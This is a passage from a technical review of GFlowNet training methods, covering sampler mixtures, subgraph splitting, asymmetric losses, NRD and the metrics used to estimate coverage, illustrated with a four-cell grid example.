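On the four-cell grid, the sampler that missed the far cell has implied rewards of 45, 5, 5 and nearly 0. Subtracting these from the true rewards leaves 45 on the far cell and nothing elsewhere. A second sampler trained on this remainder learns Z = 45, and using the first sampler 55% of the time and the second 45% of the time gives the exact target.

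A later stage can only add reward. The sampler with implied rewards of 70, 5, 5 and 20 gives the far cell 25 too little and the start cell 25 too much. Adding the missing 25 to the far cell changes the implied rewards to 70, 5, 5 and 45, which lowers TV from 0.25 to 0.11 but leaves the excess on the start cell.

Removing the known reward should also weaken the feedback loop. A GFlowNet responds only to the ratios between rewards. If the reward left between the start and a distant mode is small and even, the new sampler spreads over that region instead of staying at a nearby mode. If no reward is left there, the new sampler has to find the distant mode by chance.

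Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, adding another stage cannot make the learned distribution worse. They report better exploration and more varied samples on synthetic tests and peptide design. However, the stages must run in sequence, so extra machines cannot train them at the same time.

### Dividing the objects among parallel samplers

*Mixture of GFlowNets* trains K samplers in parallel and divides the reward between them. For each object x, a classifier outputs K shares f₁(x), …, f_K(x) that sum to 1. Sampler k trains on

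R_k(x) = R(x)·f_k(x).

After training, the program picks sampler k with probability Z_k/ΣZ_j and draws an object from it. If every sampler matches its own target, the probability of x is

Σ (Z_k/ΣZ_j)·(R(x)·f_k(x)/Z_k) = R(x)/ΣZ_j.

The shares sum to 1, so ΣZ_j is the true total and the mixture is correct however the samplers divide the objects. In the example with three samplers, the two at the first mode would divide its reward of 50 between them, so the mixture would no longer count it twice.

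The classifier learns to identify which sampler produced each object, so a sampler receives a larger share of the reward for objects it already produces often. This pushes the samplers toward different objects. If a sampler receives 10 percent of the reward for a known mode and 50 percent for an equally good mode that no sampler has found, its reward is five times higher for the missing mode. However, it has to reach that mode before it can learn this.

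A second version, MoGX, also exchanges paths between samplers. In each round, every sampler draws 1,024 paths and sends up to 128 to the samplers that are a better match according to the classifier. This gives each sampler examples from its own region early in training, when it might rarely reach that region on its own.

Younis and colleagues kept the total number of paths at 262 million while raising K from 2 to 64. With replay, both versions generally found more modes on ten-dimensional hypergrids as K grew. On the genome-design task, MoGX found 39 percent of the optima with 64 samplers, compared with 31 percent for 64 independent samplers. Both figures include every optimum found during training, whether or not the final mixture still produces it.

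The samplers share a training budget, so each gets fewer steps as their number K grows, from 128,000 at K = 2 to 4,000 at K = 64. A single GFlowNet stopped at half that budget, so the final comparison does not show whether a group would beat one sampler trained on all 262 million paths.

On a landscape with a few small, distant modes, none of the methods gained from a larger group. Younis and colleagues explain that the difficulty was reaching any mode at all, which dividing the space doesn't make easier. Only an evolutionary method, in which randomly altered samplers supply paths to one trained sampler, found every mode on this landscape, and only with groups of up to eight.

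### Splitting the construction graph

The division can also be fixed before training. In *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025) first show why it matters which region goes unexplored. They trained a sampler that builds sets of numbered elements, using only paths that never included element 1. These paths covered 91 percent of all possible sets, but the sampler failed to learn the target because the paths carried no information about that element. Training with ε-noise over all the elements succeeded.

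Their method, Subgraph Asynchronous Learning, makes sure that every early branch receives its own training:

- The program cuts the construction graph at a fixed number of steps from the start and divides the states at the cut among several workers.
- Each worker trains a sampler that starts at its own states. It also learns the flow F(s) into each starting state s, using the condition F(s)·P_F(τ|s) = R(x)·P_B(τ|x), where τ runs from s to x.
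- A final sampler, the root, learns the steps before the cut, with F(s) as the reward for reaching s.

On the four-cell grid, one worker could start at the right cell and another at the upper cell. Each would learn a flow of 27.5, which is its own cell's reward of 5 plus half of the far cell's 45. At the root, the sampler then chooses between stopping, with a reward of 45, and two moves with a flow of 27.5 each. This gives the correct first-step probabilities of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275.

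Each worker starts in its own part of the graph, so its training can't shift to other regions. But the worker can still miss a mode within its own part. If it does, the flow it learns is too low, and the root sends too few paths to that part.

da Silva and colleagues report faster discovery of high-reward objects on six tasks and more accurate distributions than with a single sampler. In a hypergrid test, the two workers took 53 and 52 seconds and the single sampler took 104. The figure of 44 seconds for the combined method must refer to the root alone, since the total includes the slower worker. The whole process would then take about 97 seconds, nearly as long as the single sampler, but use about 40 percent more processor time.

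*Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) uses another fixed division, in which each sampler produces objects from one part of the space and doesn't need to communicate with the others. On a set-building task, this method matched the accuracy of an ordinary GFlowNet in less than half the training iterations. On the hypergrid, dividing the cells by path length or by position gave similar gains.

### The cost of extra samplers

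A second sampler roughly doubles the number of policy updates per round, and SA-GFN also trains a network to measure novelty. If calculating the reward takes the most compute, it makes sense to compare methods using the same number of paths. Dall'Antonia and colleagues allowed for this in their ACE experiments by halving the batch size for ACE and SA-GFN.

Malek and colleagues found that once their samplers had discovered all the modes, on-policy training worked just as well, so the explorer could be dropped. On a grid, a researcher can see when every mode has been found, but on a large problem, a low loss could also mean that both samplers have missed the same mode. ACE reduces the explorer's weight automatically, but it relies on the same incomplete evidence, and the explorer's paths still require reward calculations even when their weight is close to zero.

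The extra sampler also adds settings to tune. Madan and colleagues chose from four learning rates and eight strengths for the novelty reward, or 32 combinations. Malek and colleagues could leave λ at 1 on the hypergrid, but had to choose it separately for each size of Bayesian network, where losses were often larger than the rewards. They also report that the Adaptive Teacher often failed numerically on large grids when its settings differed from the published ones.

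The explorer's target keeps changing because the loss, the novelty scores and ACE's two sets all change as the main sampler learns. By the time the explorer learns to reach a region, paths from it may no longer help train the main sampler. Kim and colleagues use local search on the Teacher's samples to follow these changes, but this search helps only when the new errors are close to the old ones.

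In SA-GFN and LGGFN, the explorer's reward depends on the path as well as the object. Malek and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method. If two paths to the far cell of the four-cell grid have explorer rewards of 1 and 9, a learned backward policy can satisfy balance with any total between 1 and 9 for that cell. The explorer's distribution is then partly arbitrary, which makes exploration harder to predict but does not change the main sampler's target.

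Even with extra samplers, at least one must still reach each mode, because loss can be measured only on sampled paths. Until then, exploration depends on a network's prediction about an unsampled region. SA-GFN and on-policy training both collapsed on the longest parenthesis sequences, and 64 cooperating samplers still missed 61 percent of the optima in the genome task. If every sampler misses a mode, the group's total Z is too low, just as it is for a single collapsed sampler.

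## Changing the loss or the update rule

Changing how a single sampler learns from the paths it draws takes less compute than training a second sampler. Some methods replace the squared residual with another function, while others change the balance condition or add a term to each update. These methods can't correct a mode that the sampler never visits, but they can make each rare visit have a larger effect on training.

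### Losses that penalize missing probability more

The trajectory balance loss squares the residual δ, so the sign of δ has no effect. A path with δ = −2 has about a seventh of the probability it should have, and one with δ = +2 has about seven times what it should, yet both add 4 to the loss. Too little probability is worse for coverage, because the sampler may never return to the path to correct the error.

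Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Squared Error*, proposed a loss called Linex(1), short for linear-exponential:

e^(−δ) + δ − 1.

It grows exponentially as the residual becomes more negative, but only linearly as it becomes more positive. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, arrived at the same formula as one member of a family controlled by a number a (α in the paper):

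L_a(δ) = [e^((a−1)δ) − (a−1)δ − 1] / (a−1)².

Setting a = 0 gives Linex(1), and as a approaches 1 the formula approaches half the squared residual, which is the ordinary trajectory balance loss. The last column of the table gives the size of the loss's derivative at δ = −13.8, where a path has a millionth of its correct probability. This value determines how strongly one visit to the path raises its probability.

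| Loss | a | Loss at δ = −2 | Loss at δ = +2 | Weight of one visit at δ = −13.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linex(1) | 0 | 4.39 | 1.14 | 1,000,000 |
| Linex(1/2) | 0.5 | 2.87 | 1.47 | 2,000 |
| Intermediate | 0.75 | 2.38 | 1.70 | 122 |
| Half the squared residual | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 13.8 |
| Pearson | 2 | 1.14 | 4.39 | 1 |

With the squared loss, the expected pull towards a neglected mode fades as visits become rarer. Linex(1) cancels this effect exactly. If the estimate of Z is correct, a path's probability times its weight is

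P_F(τ)·(e^(−δ) − 1) = P*(τ) − P_F(τ),

where P*(τ) is the path's probability under a correct sampler. The expected pull therefore equals the missing probability, however rarely the sampler takes the path.

In a real run, that pull comes from a single update with a weight of a million, which occurs about once in a million samples. A shorter run will probably never include that update, and a run that does may become unstable. Linex(1) changes what happens after a visit but does not affect how long the sampler takes to make one.

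Both papers prove that on-policy training with any convex loss of this kind follows the gradient of a particular divergence. For the squared loss, this is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Whitammer and colleagues had shown. For Linex(1), it is the forward divergence, which normally requires samples from the target. Linex(1) avoids needing them by reweighting the sampler's own paths, which produces the huge weights. The link to a divergence no longer holds in off-policy training, but with full support, the correct sampler is still the only solution for every loss in the family.

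### Tests of the asymmetric losses

Hu and colleagues compared four losses on hypergrids of side 20, using on-policy paths. The squared loss converged most slowly in four dimensions and failed completely in five, while the others worked in most cases. Where all four converged, they ended with almost the same error, as expected, because they have the same solution.

On 120-bit sequences with 60 targets, trajectory balance with the squared loss found every target in one of five runs, while Linex(1) and Linex(1/2) found every target in all five. This is a loose test, because a target counted as found once a sample came within 30 bits of it. The choice of loss mattered much less with detailed balance, where the squared loss also found every target in all five runs.

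Linex(1) ranked the test sequences less accurately than the squared loss, with a rank correlation between probability and reward of 0.74 against 0.81, although the squared-loss figure excludes collapsed runs. One possible reason is that Linex(1) removes excess probability slowly. Its weight on an over-allocated path never exceeds 1, whereas the weight from half the squared residual keeps growing with the error. On molecules, the squared loss gave a higher average reward, and the two Linex losses gave more varied samples.

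Fawkes and Hartford saw the same pattern on a two-dimensional grid with four modes. The losses with a = 0 and a = 0.5 found all four faster than ordinary trajectory balance, while the Pearson loss stayed at the first mode it found.

Large weights also caused problems in the molecule experiments, which used SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet restricted to molecules that chemists can synthesize. Stable training required values of a much closer to 1. At a = 0.75 the molecules were more varied than with trajectory balance, but at a = 1.2 the sampler collapsed. Raising a from 0.75 to 1.2 during training produced the most varied high-reward molecules. This schedule suits a search for good candidates, but the result does not show that the sampler matched its target distribution.

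### Unequal weights for the forward and backward policies

Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, change the balance condition itself. They picture a walker that moves forward through the construction graph half the time, following P_F, and backward half the time, following P_B. Balance means that the walker crosses each arrow equally often in both directions. Their method, α-GFN, makes the walker move forward with probability α instead. For a path of n steps, counting the decision to stop, the condition becomes

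α^n·Z·P_F(τ) = (1−α)^n·R(x)·P_B(τ|x).

This adds n·log(α/(1−α)) to the residual, so a fixed α leads to the wrong distribution when paths differ in length. On the four-cell grid, the start cell takes one step and the far cell takes three. At α = 0.9, each extra step divides an object's share by nine. A perfectly trained sampler would stop at the start cell 96 percent of the time and reach the far cell 1 percent of the time, when each should get 45 percent. To correct this, Chen and colleagues keep α fixed for the first part of training and then move it gradually back to 0.5. In one molecule run, the rank correlation with reward rose from about 0.4 to 0.5 during this second part.

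In the set-building task, every path has the same length, so the extra factor is the same for all of them and the learned Z can absorb it. With trajectory balance, a fixed α is then equivalent to starting from a different estimate of Z. On the largest sets, ordinary trajectory balance found no modes and α-GFN found 592, but some of this gain may come from a better starting estimate.

Chen and colleagues claim that their method finds up to ten times more modes. The clearest case is a variant of detailed balance that credits partial objects with some of the reward. On the largest sets, its mode count rose from 248 to 2,239, while the rank correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Most gains were much smaller. On the molecule task, the mode count for trajectory balance rose from 38.4 to 40.2, with standard deviations of 5 to 6. For the other four losses on that task, the reported count is the best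 of eight values of α, while the baseline had only one setting, so the comparison favours the new method.

Chen and colleagues associate a high α with exploiting known rewards and a low α with exploring. In the molecule experiments, with all five losses, training with α = 0.9 found more modes than training with α = 0.5, and training with α = 0.1 found fewer. The extra modes therefore seem to come from moving probability away from low-reward objects rather than from reaching neglected regions.

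### Comparing paths in pairs

Contrastive balance removes Z from training. da Silva, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets*, introduced it while looking for a way to combine samplers trained on separate data. For two paths τ and τ′, ending at x and x′, the condition is

R(x′)·P_F(τ)/P_B(τ|x) = R(x)·P_F(τ′)/P_B(τ′|x′).

The loss is the squared difference between the two residuals, [δ(τ) − δ(τ′)]², in which log Z cancels. If this loss is zero for every pair of paths, the sampler is correct.

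In on-policy training, this loss has the same weakness as trajectory balance. Da Silva and colleagues prove that its expected gradient is four times that of the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, compared with twice for trajectory balance. The loss can be zero when every path comes from one mode, as with the group estimate of log Z that Bartoldson and colleagues use, and only a path from a missing mode would reveal the error.

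Contrastive balance converged fastest on multisets, evolutionary trees and Bayesian networks, and about as fast as detailed balance on a 9×9 grid and on sequences. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that it trains faster because it has fewer quantities to learn. On multisets, it converged faster than trajectory balance at every learning rate they tried for log Z, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the difference.

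### Seeking errors with a single sampler

Standard training leaves out the score term of the full gradient, which moves probability away from paths with large errors. In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, from October 2026, Dall'Antonia and colleagues reverse its sign so that the sampler seeks those paths. They start from a game in which a GFlowNet tries to reduce its loss while a separate sampler looks for paths where the loss is large. They then let one policy play both roles:

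change in parameters = −E[∇L] + E[L·∇log Q],

where L = δ² and Q is the behaviour distribution. This is the naive version, and it can come to rest at a wrong distribution.

Suppose the sampler takes one path with probability 0.25 and another with probability 0.75, and their residuals δ are +3 and −1. The average residual is zero, so the estimate of Z does not change. Each path's probability changes according to a weight of −2δ from ordinary training plus δ² from the new term.

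| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Correct probability | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| Residual | +3 | −1 |
| Weight in ordinary training | −6 | +2 |
| Weight in the naive version | +3 | +3 |
| Weight in the final method | −6 | +3 |

In the naive version, both weights are +3. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, pushing both paths up equally changes nothing, and the sampler keeps taking the first path about 40 times too often. The equilibrium is also stable in this example, so training returns to the wrong answer after a small disturbance.

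The cause is the new term's effect on over-allocated paths. It raises the probability of a path that already has too much, which produces more samples of that path and reinforces the error. The final method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics (NRD), therefore applies the term only where the residual is negative:

change in parameters = −E[∇L] + E[L⁻·∇log Q],

where L⁻ is δ² for a negative residual and 0 otherwise.

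On-policy, this multiplies the weight of an under-allocated path by 1 + |δ|/2. At a residual of −13.8, the weight rises about eightfold, from 27.6 to 218. The sampler still has to take the path first, and if it does so only once in a million draws, the first visit takes as long with NRD as with ordinary training.

NRD is closely related to a change of loss, although Dall'Antonia and colleagues distinguish the two. In on-policy training, NRD gives the forward policy exactly the update it would get from a loss of δ² for positive residuals and δ² + |δ|³/3 for negative ones. On the scale of the earlier table, one visit with a residual of −13.8 has a weight of 109, close to the 122 for a = 0.75, so NRD is a much milder correction than Linex(1). Unlike the equivalent loss, NRD leaves the updates to Z and to a separate backward policy unchanged. The equivalence is also no longer exact once training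 includes off-policy paths.

### What the convergence theorems assume

The convergence theorems for NRD treat training as a continuous process with exact averages, so they leave out the noise from sampling a finite batch. The main results also assume a finite set of paths, positive rewards, a fixed backward policy, and a separate adjustable probability for every path. Under these conditions:

- NRD and trajectory balance have the same single equilibrium with all path probabilities positive, and it is the correct sampler. This holds on-policy and when a fixed share of complete paths comes from another full-support distribution.
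- Let D be the gap between the largest and smallest values of log(P_F/P*) over all paths. From the same state, NRD reduces D at least as fast as trajectory balance whenever trajectory balance reduces it.
- On-policy, NRD converges to the correct distribution and the correct Z from any starting point where every path has positive probability.

The rate guaranteed by the proof can be extremely low. D shrinks at a rate of at least 4c², where c is the smallest correct path probability times the initial value of e^(−D). If D starts at 13.8 and the smallest correct path probability is 0.25, the guaranteed rate is about 2.5 × 10^−13.

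A further theorem shows that, from the same start, NRD reaches any given closeness to the target before trajectory balance does. The theorem applies to one-dimensional exponential families, which are distributions with a single adjustable parameter, such as a Poisson distribution with an unknown mean, and it assumes on-policy training in which Z adjusts instantly. With only two paths, NRD's lead grows without limit as the starting error increases.

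For any differentiable model, including a neural network, NRD and trajectory balance behave almost identically near the correct sampler, because the extra term depends on the square of the residual. Any gain must therefore come earlier in training. None of the theorems guarantees that a neural sampler trained on batches will escape a collapsed state.

### Experiments with equal update budgets

Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested NRD on a 31×31 version of Rings, with random actions 10 percent of the time. Every method got 2,600 policy updates. Methods with an explorer use two updates per round, one for each sampler, so they trained for 1,300 rounds. Over four random seeds, NRD reached an average estimated TV of 0.110, compared with 0.639 for trajectory balance. The outer ring is four times as long as the inner one and holds about 80 percent of the reward. A sampler that gave the outer ring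 16 percent of the probability and was otherwise correct would have a TV of about 0.639.

NRD also had the lowest average error on 8 Gaussians, on a pair of crescents called Moons, and on a 15×15 hypergrid, although SA-GFN came close on 8 Gaussians. The TV values are estimates from ten backward paths per cell, even though these spaces are small enough to calculate TV exactly.

In the peptide test, which measured discovery, the samplers built sequences of up to ten amino acids. A sequence qualified if at least one of five classifiers gave it at least a 95 percent probability of antimicrobial activity. The program drew 1,000 sequences from the main sampler before training and after every 100 policy updates, up to 3,000 updates, and counted the distinct ones that qualified. The table gives the geometric mean of the counts over four seeds.

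| Method | Distinct qualifying peptides |
|---|---|
| NRD | 11,637 |
| ACE | 2,674 |
| Linex(1) | 953 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 218 |
| Trajectory balance | 111 |
| Contrastive balance | 107 |
| SA-GFN | 81 |

NRD's count is high for a maximum of 31,000 draws, but ACE's was higher in one of the four seeds. The count is also weak evidence about proportions, because a sampler could find thousands of qualifying variants within one region.

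NRD, ACE and SA-GFN had equal numbers of policy updates, but NRD used twice as much data. It drew 4,096 training paths in each of 3,000 rounds, or 12.3 million in total. ACE and SA-GFN each drew 4,096 between their two samplers in each of 1,500 rounds, or 6.1 million. If calculating the reward took up most of the computation, NRD would have had twice as much compute as either of the other two.

Results were more mixed on eight other tasks, where ACE and NRD had the same number of rounds and training paths. The score was the average log reward of the 200 best objects found. NRD scored highest on a knapsack problem, trajectory balance on two multiset tasks, Adaptive Teacher on binary sequences, and ACE on all four tasks with larger alphabets. On one of those four, ACE averaged 42.0, NRD 40.8 and trajectory balance 39.6. Several of the differences were small compared with the variation between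 seeds.

The settings also differed between methods. Linex(1) ran at a fifth of the usual policy learning rate on Rings and a tenth on peptides, probably because its exponential weights make faster training unstable. With a fixed budget, the lower rate could explain part of its deficit. NRD's extra term can follow either the forward policy or the behaviour distribution, which includes random actions. Including them reduced the error over training in 30 of 32 comparisons on the structured tasks, but in only 7 of 16 on the grids.

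### How the rankings compare across papers

Each method looks best in the paper that introduced it, so results from other groups matter more. The evidence is strongest for penalizing missing probability more heavily. Hu and colleagues tested a loss that does this, Linex(1), and Fawkes and Hartford tested it separately. Both groups found modes faster with it than with the squared loss. Dall'Antonia and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, still found almost nine times as many sequences with Linex(1) as with trajectory balance in their peptide test.

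Independent tests also support SA-GFN and Adaptive Teacher on large hypergrids. Malek and colleagues, whose own method competes with both, found that each reduced TV from 0.75 to a few hundredths. SA-GFN did much worse on peptides, where it found fewer sequences than ordinary trajectory balance, although Madan and colleagues had reported that it found better molecules and more modes. Its novelty reward may lead to unproductive exploration when there are trillions of possible peptides.

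The two peptide comparisons gave largely similar results for ACE. Dall'Antonia and colleagues reported in *Avoid What You Know* that ACE found about ten times as many active sequences as other methods. In the later test, it found 12 times as many as Adaptive Teacher and 24 times as many as trajectory balance, but fewer than a quarter as many as NRD. The two papers share three authors, so the later test is not an independent check. One of the three, Diego Mesquita, also helped develop contrastive balance.

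The results for NRD and α-GFN each come from the paper that proposed the method. They don't show which method is better, because Dall'Antonia and colleagues did not include α-GFN in their comparison and the two papers count modes on different tasks.

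## Estimating coverage when the objects cannot be listed

Nobody can calculate total variation distance (TV) exactly on large problems, so researchers draw samples, count modes, or compare probabilities with rewards on a limited set of objects. These substitutes can detect errors in regions the sampler visits, but many of them give a collapsed sampler a good score.

The most direct substitute compares how often each object appears in a sample with its target probability, but it is unreliable when there are more objects than draws. In *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) drew 100,000 objects from samplers trained on a four-dimensional hypergrid of side 32, which has about a million cells. They reported the summed absolute difference, which is twice TV. Trajectory balance scored 1.875 in every run, the same as a sampler confined to one of the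 16 corners would score. Their own method scored 0.663 and detailed balance 0.674. Under their reward formula, even a perfect sampler would score about 0.62, because most rewarded cells would appear only about once on average. The score can therefore be used to detect the loss of 15 modes, but it hardly distinguishes the better samplers. Their method also had an advantage on this grid, since half of each training batch came from the true target distribution.

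### Counting what training has found

Researchers usually compute mode counts and top-k reward (the average reward of the k best objects, often with k = 100) over all objects found during training, not just those the final sampler produces.

Lei and colleagues counted modes during training and again in 100,000 draws from the final sampler. The task was to build 14-letter RNA strings, and 8,967 of the 268 million possible strings were modes.

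| Method | Modes found in training | Modes in the final sampler's output |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 3,206 | 592 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 3,357 | 620 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 5,397 | 605 |
| Stable GFlowNets | 3,483 | 704 |

The Adaptive Teacher found 68 percent more modes than trajectory balance during training, but only 2 percent more in the final output, a difference well within the variation between runs. The training and final counts are not directly comparable, because training covered about 1.6 million paths and the final count used 100,000 draws. The final count is more relevant, but we can't tell whether 704 modes is good without knowing how many a correct sampler would produce in the same number of draws.

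A coding error showed how far these measures can mislead. Forward-looking (FL) and learned energy decomposition (LED) GFlowNets give credit to partly built objects by splitting the flow into two factors. For the method to be correct, the flow into a finished object must equal its reward. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva and colleagues prove that without this constraint, a sampler with zero loss follows

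P_T(x) ∝ R(x)·F̃(x),

where F̃(x) is a leftover flow that the loss does not determine. They trained both methods without the constraint on sets and multisets. Both found more modes and better top-100 objects than ordinary trajectory balance, although trajectory balance learned the target accurately and they did not. The lead author of the LED method confirmed to them that his code for the set task had omitted the constraint, and said that his other experiments were correct.

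The same trade-off can arise by design. In *Signal from Structure*, Larouche and Durand (2026) trained samplers partly on upper bounds for the rewards of unseen objects. When they kept only bounds above the best reward found so far, top-100 reward improved but the samplers matched the target less closely.

### Average reward

The accuracy score is the sampler's average reward as a percentage of the correct value, as in the SIX6 and PHO4 results. Kim and colleagues cap it at 100:

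accuracy = 100 × min(E_sampler[R] / E_target[R], 1).

The score does not detect missing modes if the remaining ones are equally good. When a target has four modes with the same pattern of rewards, a sampler that reproduces only one of them matches the target's average reward and scores 100 percent, even though its total variation (TV) distance from the target is 0.75.

The cap also hides the effect of the coding error. If F̃ equaled R, a sampler with that error would sample in proportion to the square of the reward. On the four-cell grid, its average reward would be 44.5 instead of 41, so its accuracy would be capped at 100 percent despite a TV of 0.09. Da Silva and colleagues found that the unconstrained FL and LED samplers scored 100 percent on both sets and multisets, while trajectory balance scored 94 percent on sets and 81 percent on multisets.

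Accuracy and mode counts can also rank methods differently. Niu and colleagues tested ten methods on the PHO4 task, and the method that found the most modes ranked seventh in accuracy, although all ten accuracies were within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

Calculating the score requires either a complete list of objects or samples from the target, because its denominator is E_target[R].

### Correlation between probability and reward

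A correct sampler satisfies log P_T(x) = log R(x) − log Z, so a plot of log probability against log reward is a straight line with slope 1. Researchers often estimate the probability of each object in a test set and report the correlation. *GFlowState* (Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026), which presents a visualization tool for GFlowNet training, describes this as a typical summary measure and advises that the test set should cover the full range of rewards, not just the best objects.

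The range matters because correlation depends on the spread of the rewards as well as on the sampler's errors. If log reward has a standard deviation s in the test set, and the errors in log probability are independent of it with standard deviation e, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²).

With e = 1, the same sampler has a correlation of 0.95 on a test set covering a wide range of rewards (s = 3) but 0.29 on a test set containing only good objects (s = 0.3).

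The choice of modes in the test set matters even more. The four-cell sampler that never found the far cell gives the other three cells the correct probabilities relative to one another. The correlation is 1 on those three cells but falls to −0.45 when the far cell is added. A test set made from objects found in training would contain only the first three cells, so it would not reveal the collapse.

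Correlation also does not measure the slope. A sampler that samples in proportion to the square root of the reward has a slope of 0.5 and a correlation of 1, but on the four-cell grid it gives each poor cell 12.5 percent of the probability instead of 5 percent. Reporting the slope would reveal this error. However, neither the slope nor the correlation changes if the sampler gives every test object four times its correct probability. This happens when there are four equal modes and the sampler and the test set both miss the same three.

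### Estimating the probability of one object

The correlation test needs P_T(x), which is a sum over all paths to x. When there are too many paths to add up, the backward policy can supply a random sample of them. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_B(τ|x) gives

P_T(x) = Σ P_F(τ) = Σ P_B(τ|x) · [P_F(τ)/P_B(τ|x)] = E[P_F(τ)/P_B(τ|x)],

where the average is over paths drawn from the backward policy. The program takes the object apart at random K times, calculates the ratio for each path and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased if the backward policy can produce every path that the forward policy can. Its variance is

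(1/K) · [Σ P_F(τ)²/P_B(τ|x) − P_T(x)²].

The variance is zero if the ratio is the same on every path to x, which can be true even when the sampler gives x the wrong probability. For example, two paths lead to the far cell of the four-cell grid, and the backward policy chooses each half the time. If the forward policy gives each path a probability of 0.225, both ratios are 0.45 and one path is enough to find the cell's probability exactly. If it gives them probabilities of 0.44 and 0.01, the ratios are 0.88 and 0.02. Their average is still 0.45, but the standard deviation is 0.43, so an estimate from 100 paths has a standard error of 0.043.

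When the two policies disagree strongly, most runs underestimate the object's forward probability. Consider an object with 1,000 paths that are equally likely under the backward policy, where one path carries 90 percent of the object's forward probability. A sample of ten backward paths misses that path 99 percent of the time, and the estimate is then a tenth of the true value. The object therefore appears neglected when it may not be. Sampling more paths, or using a backward policy trained to match the forward one, reduces the error.

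The method starts from a finished object, so it can show that the sampler neglects a known molecule but can't find an unknown one.

### Flow consistency in subgraphs

Da Silva and colleagues proposed flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS) as a replacement for mode counts and accuracy. It compares probabilities within small groups of objects, where Z cancels:

- The program draws a subset S of β objects and finds P_T(x) for each one, exactly or from backward paths.
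- It rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1 within S, and does the same for the rewards.
- It calculates the TV between the two rescaled distributions, then averages the result over many subsets.

With β = 2, the four-cell grid has six possible subsets. The table gives the TV within each pair for the sampler that never found the far cell and for the one that gives the start cell 70 percent and the far cell 20 percent.

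| Pair | Mode never found | Mode given too much |
|---|---|---|
| Start and far | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Start and a poor cell (two pairs) | 0 | 0.03 |
| Far and a poor cell (two pairs) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The two poor cells | 0 | 0 |
| Average (FCS) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| True TV | 0.45 | 0.25 |

FCS ranks the two samplers correctly, although its values differ from TV. But if the subsets never include the far cell, the first sampler's FCS is exactly 0.

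Da Silva and colleagues prove that if every subset of size β has a positive chance of selection, FCS is zero only for a correct sampler. In their implementation, each subset contains the finished objects from a batch of paths drawn from "a fixed policy", which the paper does not name. They used 32 batches of up to 128 objects, or at most 4,096 in total. If the policy is the trained sampler, a mode that it samples with probability one in a million has at most about a 0.4 percent chance of appearing in at least one subset. The theorem's condition still holds, but FCS will almost always miss that mode in practice, just as a sampler with full support can miss modes in finite training.

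Choosing objects uniformly from the whole space wouldn't solve this. On the RNA task with 8,967 modes, 4,096 uniformly chosen strings would have only a 13 percent chance of including any of them. To include a missed mode reliably, someone has to add its objects to the subsets deliberately.

In tests, FCS had a rank correlation with true TV of 0.99 on sets and 0.90 on sequences, and took up to a thousand times less computation. These tasks had no separated modes, because the log reward was a sum of one term per element of a set or per position in a sequence. The plotted TV values reached only about 0.04 for sets and 0.2 for sequences. The results are good evidence that FCS measures errors among objects the sampler visits, but they don't test whether it detects mode collapse. FCS identified the unconstrained FL and LED samplers as wrong because their errors affected the relative probabilities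 of objects they produced.

The theory also gives a limit on the difference between FCS and TV when the subsets follow a particular distribution:

|TV − FCS| ≤ (n/2β) · max |P_T(S) − π(S)|,

where n is the number of objects, π is the target, and the maximum is over all subsets of size β. There are 601 million ways to choose 16 elements from 32. With β = 128, the factor n/2β is 2.3 million, so the limit says nothing unless the sampler is already correct to within 4 × 10^−7 on every subset. Estimating FCS from 32 subsets adds another 0.43 to the guarantee at 95 percent confidence.

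### When a low loss limits TV

A small average loss allows large errors on rare paths. Lei and colleagues prove that a small loss on every path does not. If the residual lies between −c and c on all paths, then for trajectory balance

TV ≤ 1 − e^(−2c).

The proof writes Ẑ for the learned estimate and has three steps:

- The assumption gives Ẑ·P_F(τ) between e^(−c) and e^c times R(x)·P_B(τ|x). Adding up all paths shows that Ẑ is between e^(−c) and e^c times the true Z.
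- Combining the two limits gives P_T(x) ≥ e^(−2c)·R(x)/Z for every object, so no object can lose more than a fixed fraction of its probability.
- TV equals 1 minus the overlap between the two distributions, and the overlap is at least e^(−2c).

A limit of c = 0.1 guarantees a total variation (TV) distance below 0.18. For detailed balance, errors can accumulate across steps, so c is multiplied by the length of the longest path. If that path has 20 steps, the same c guarantees only a TV distance below 0.98.

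The loss can be huge even when the TV is tiny, so the reverse does not hold. In a tree with three branches at each of ten steps and equal rewards, giving one of the 59,049 objects a millionth of its correct probability produces a loss of 191 on that object's path but a TV of only 0.00002.

Nobody can check every path, so Lei and colleagues also derive a guarantee from samples. It uses n paths from the sampler and m paths from the target, where each target path comes from drawing an object in proportion to its reward and taking it apart with the backward policy. If every residual in both groups lies between −c and c, then with confidence 1 − 2α

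TV ≤ e^(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n.

The limit is 0.23 for 1,000 paths of each kind, c = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of possible objects, so the guarantee is as strong for 10^16 molecules as for a small grid.

The test detects missing modes mainly through the target samples. The sampler that kept one of four equal modes would pass the test on its own paths with c = 0, but about three quarters of the target paths would lead to missing modes, where the residuals are strongly negative.

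On the RNA task, Lei and colleagues replaced the target samples with draws from a buffer of the 10,000 best strings found so far. The guarantee then covers only the relative probabilities within that buffer. It extends to the whole space if the buffer holds nearly all the reward and the learned Z matches the buffer's total reward, but checking whether the buffer holds that much again requires Z. In one long run, they combined their method with the Adaptive Teacher and found 98.8 percent of the modes, a figure they could calculate only because they had a complete list of them. Their buffer may therefore have been nearly complete.

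### With Z known, the sampler's own output is enough

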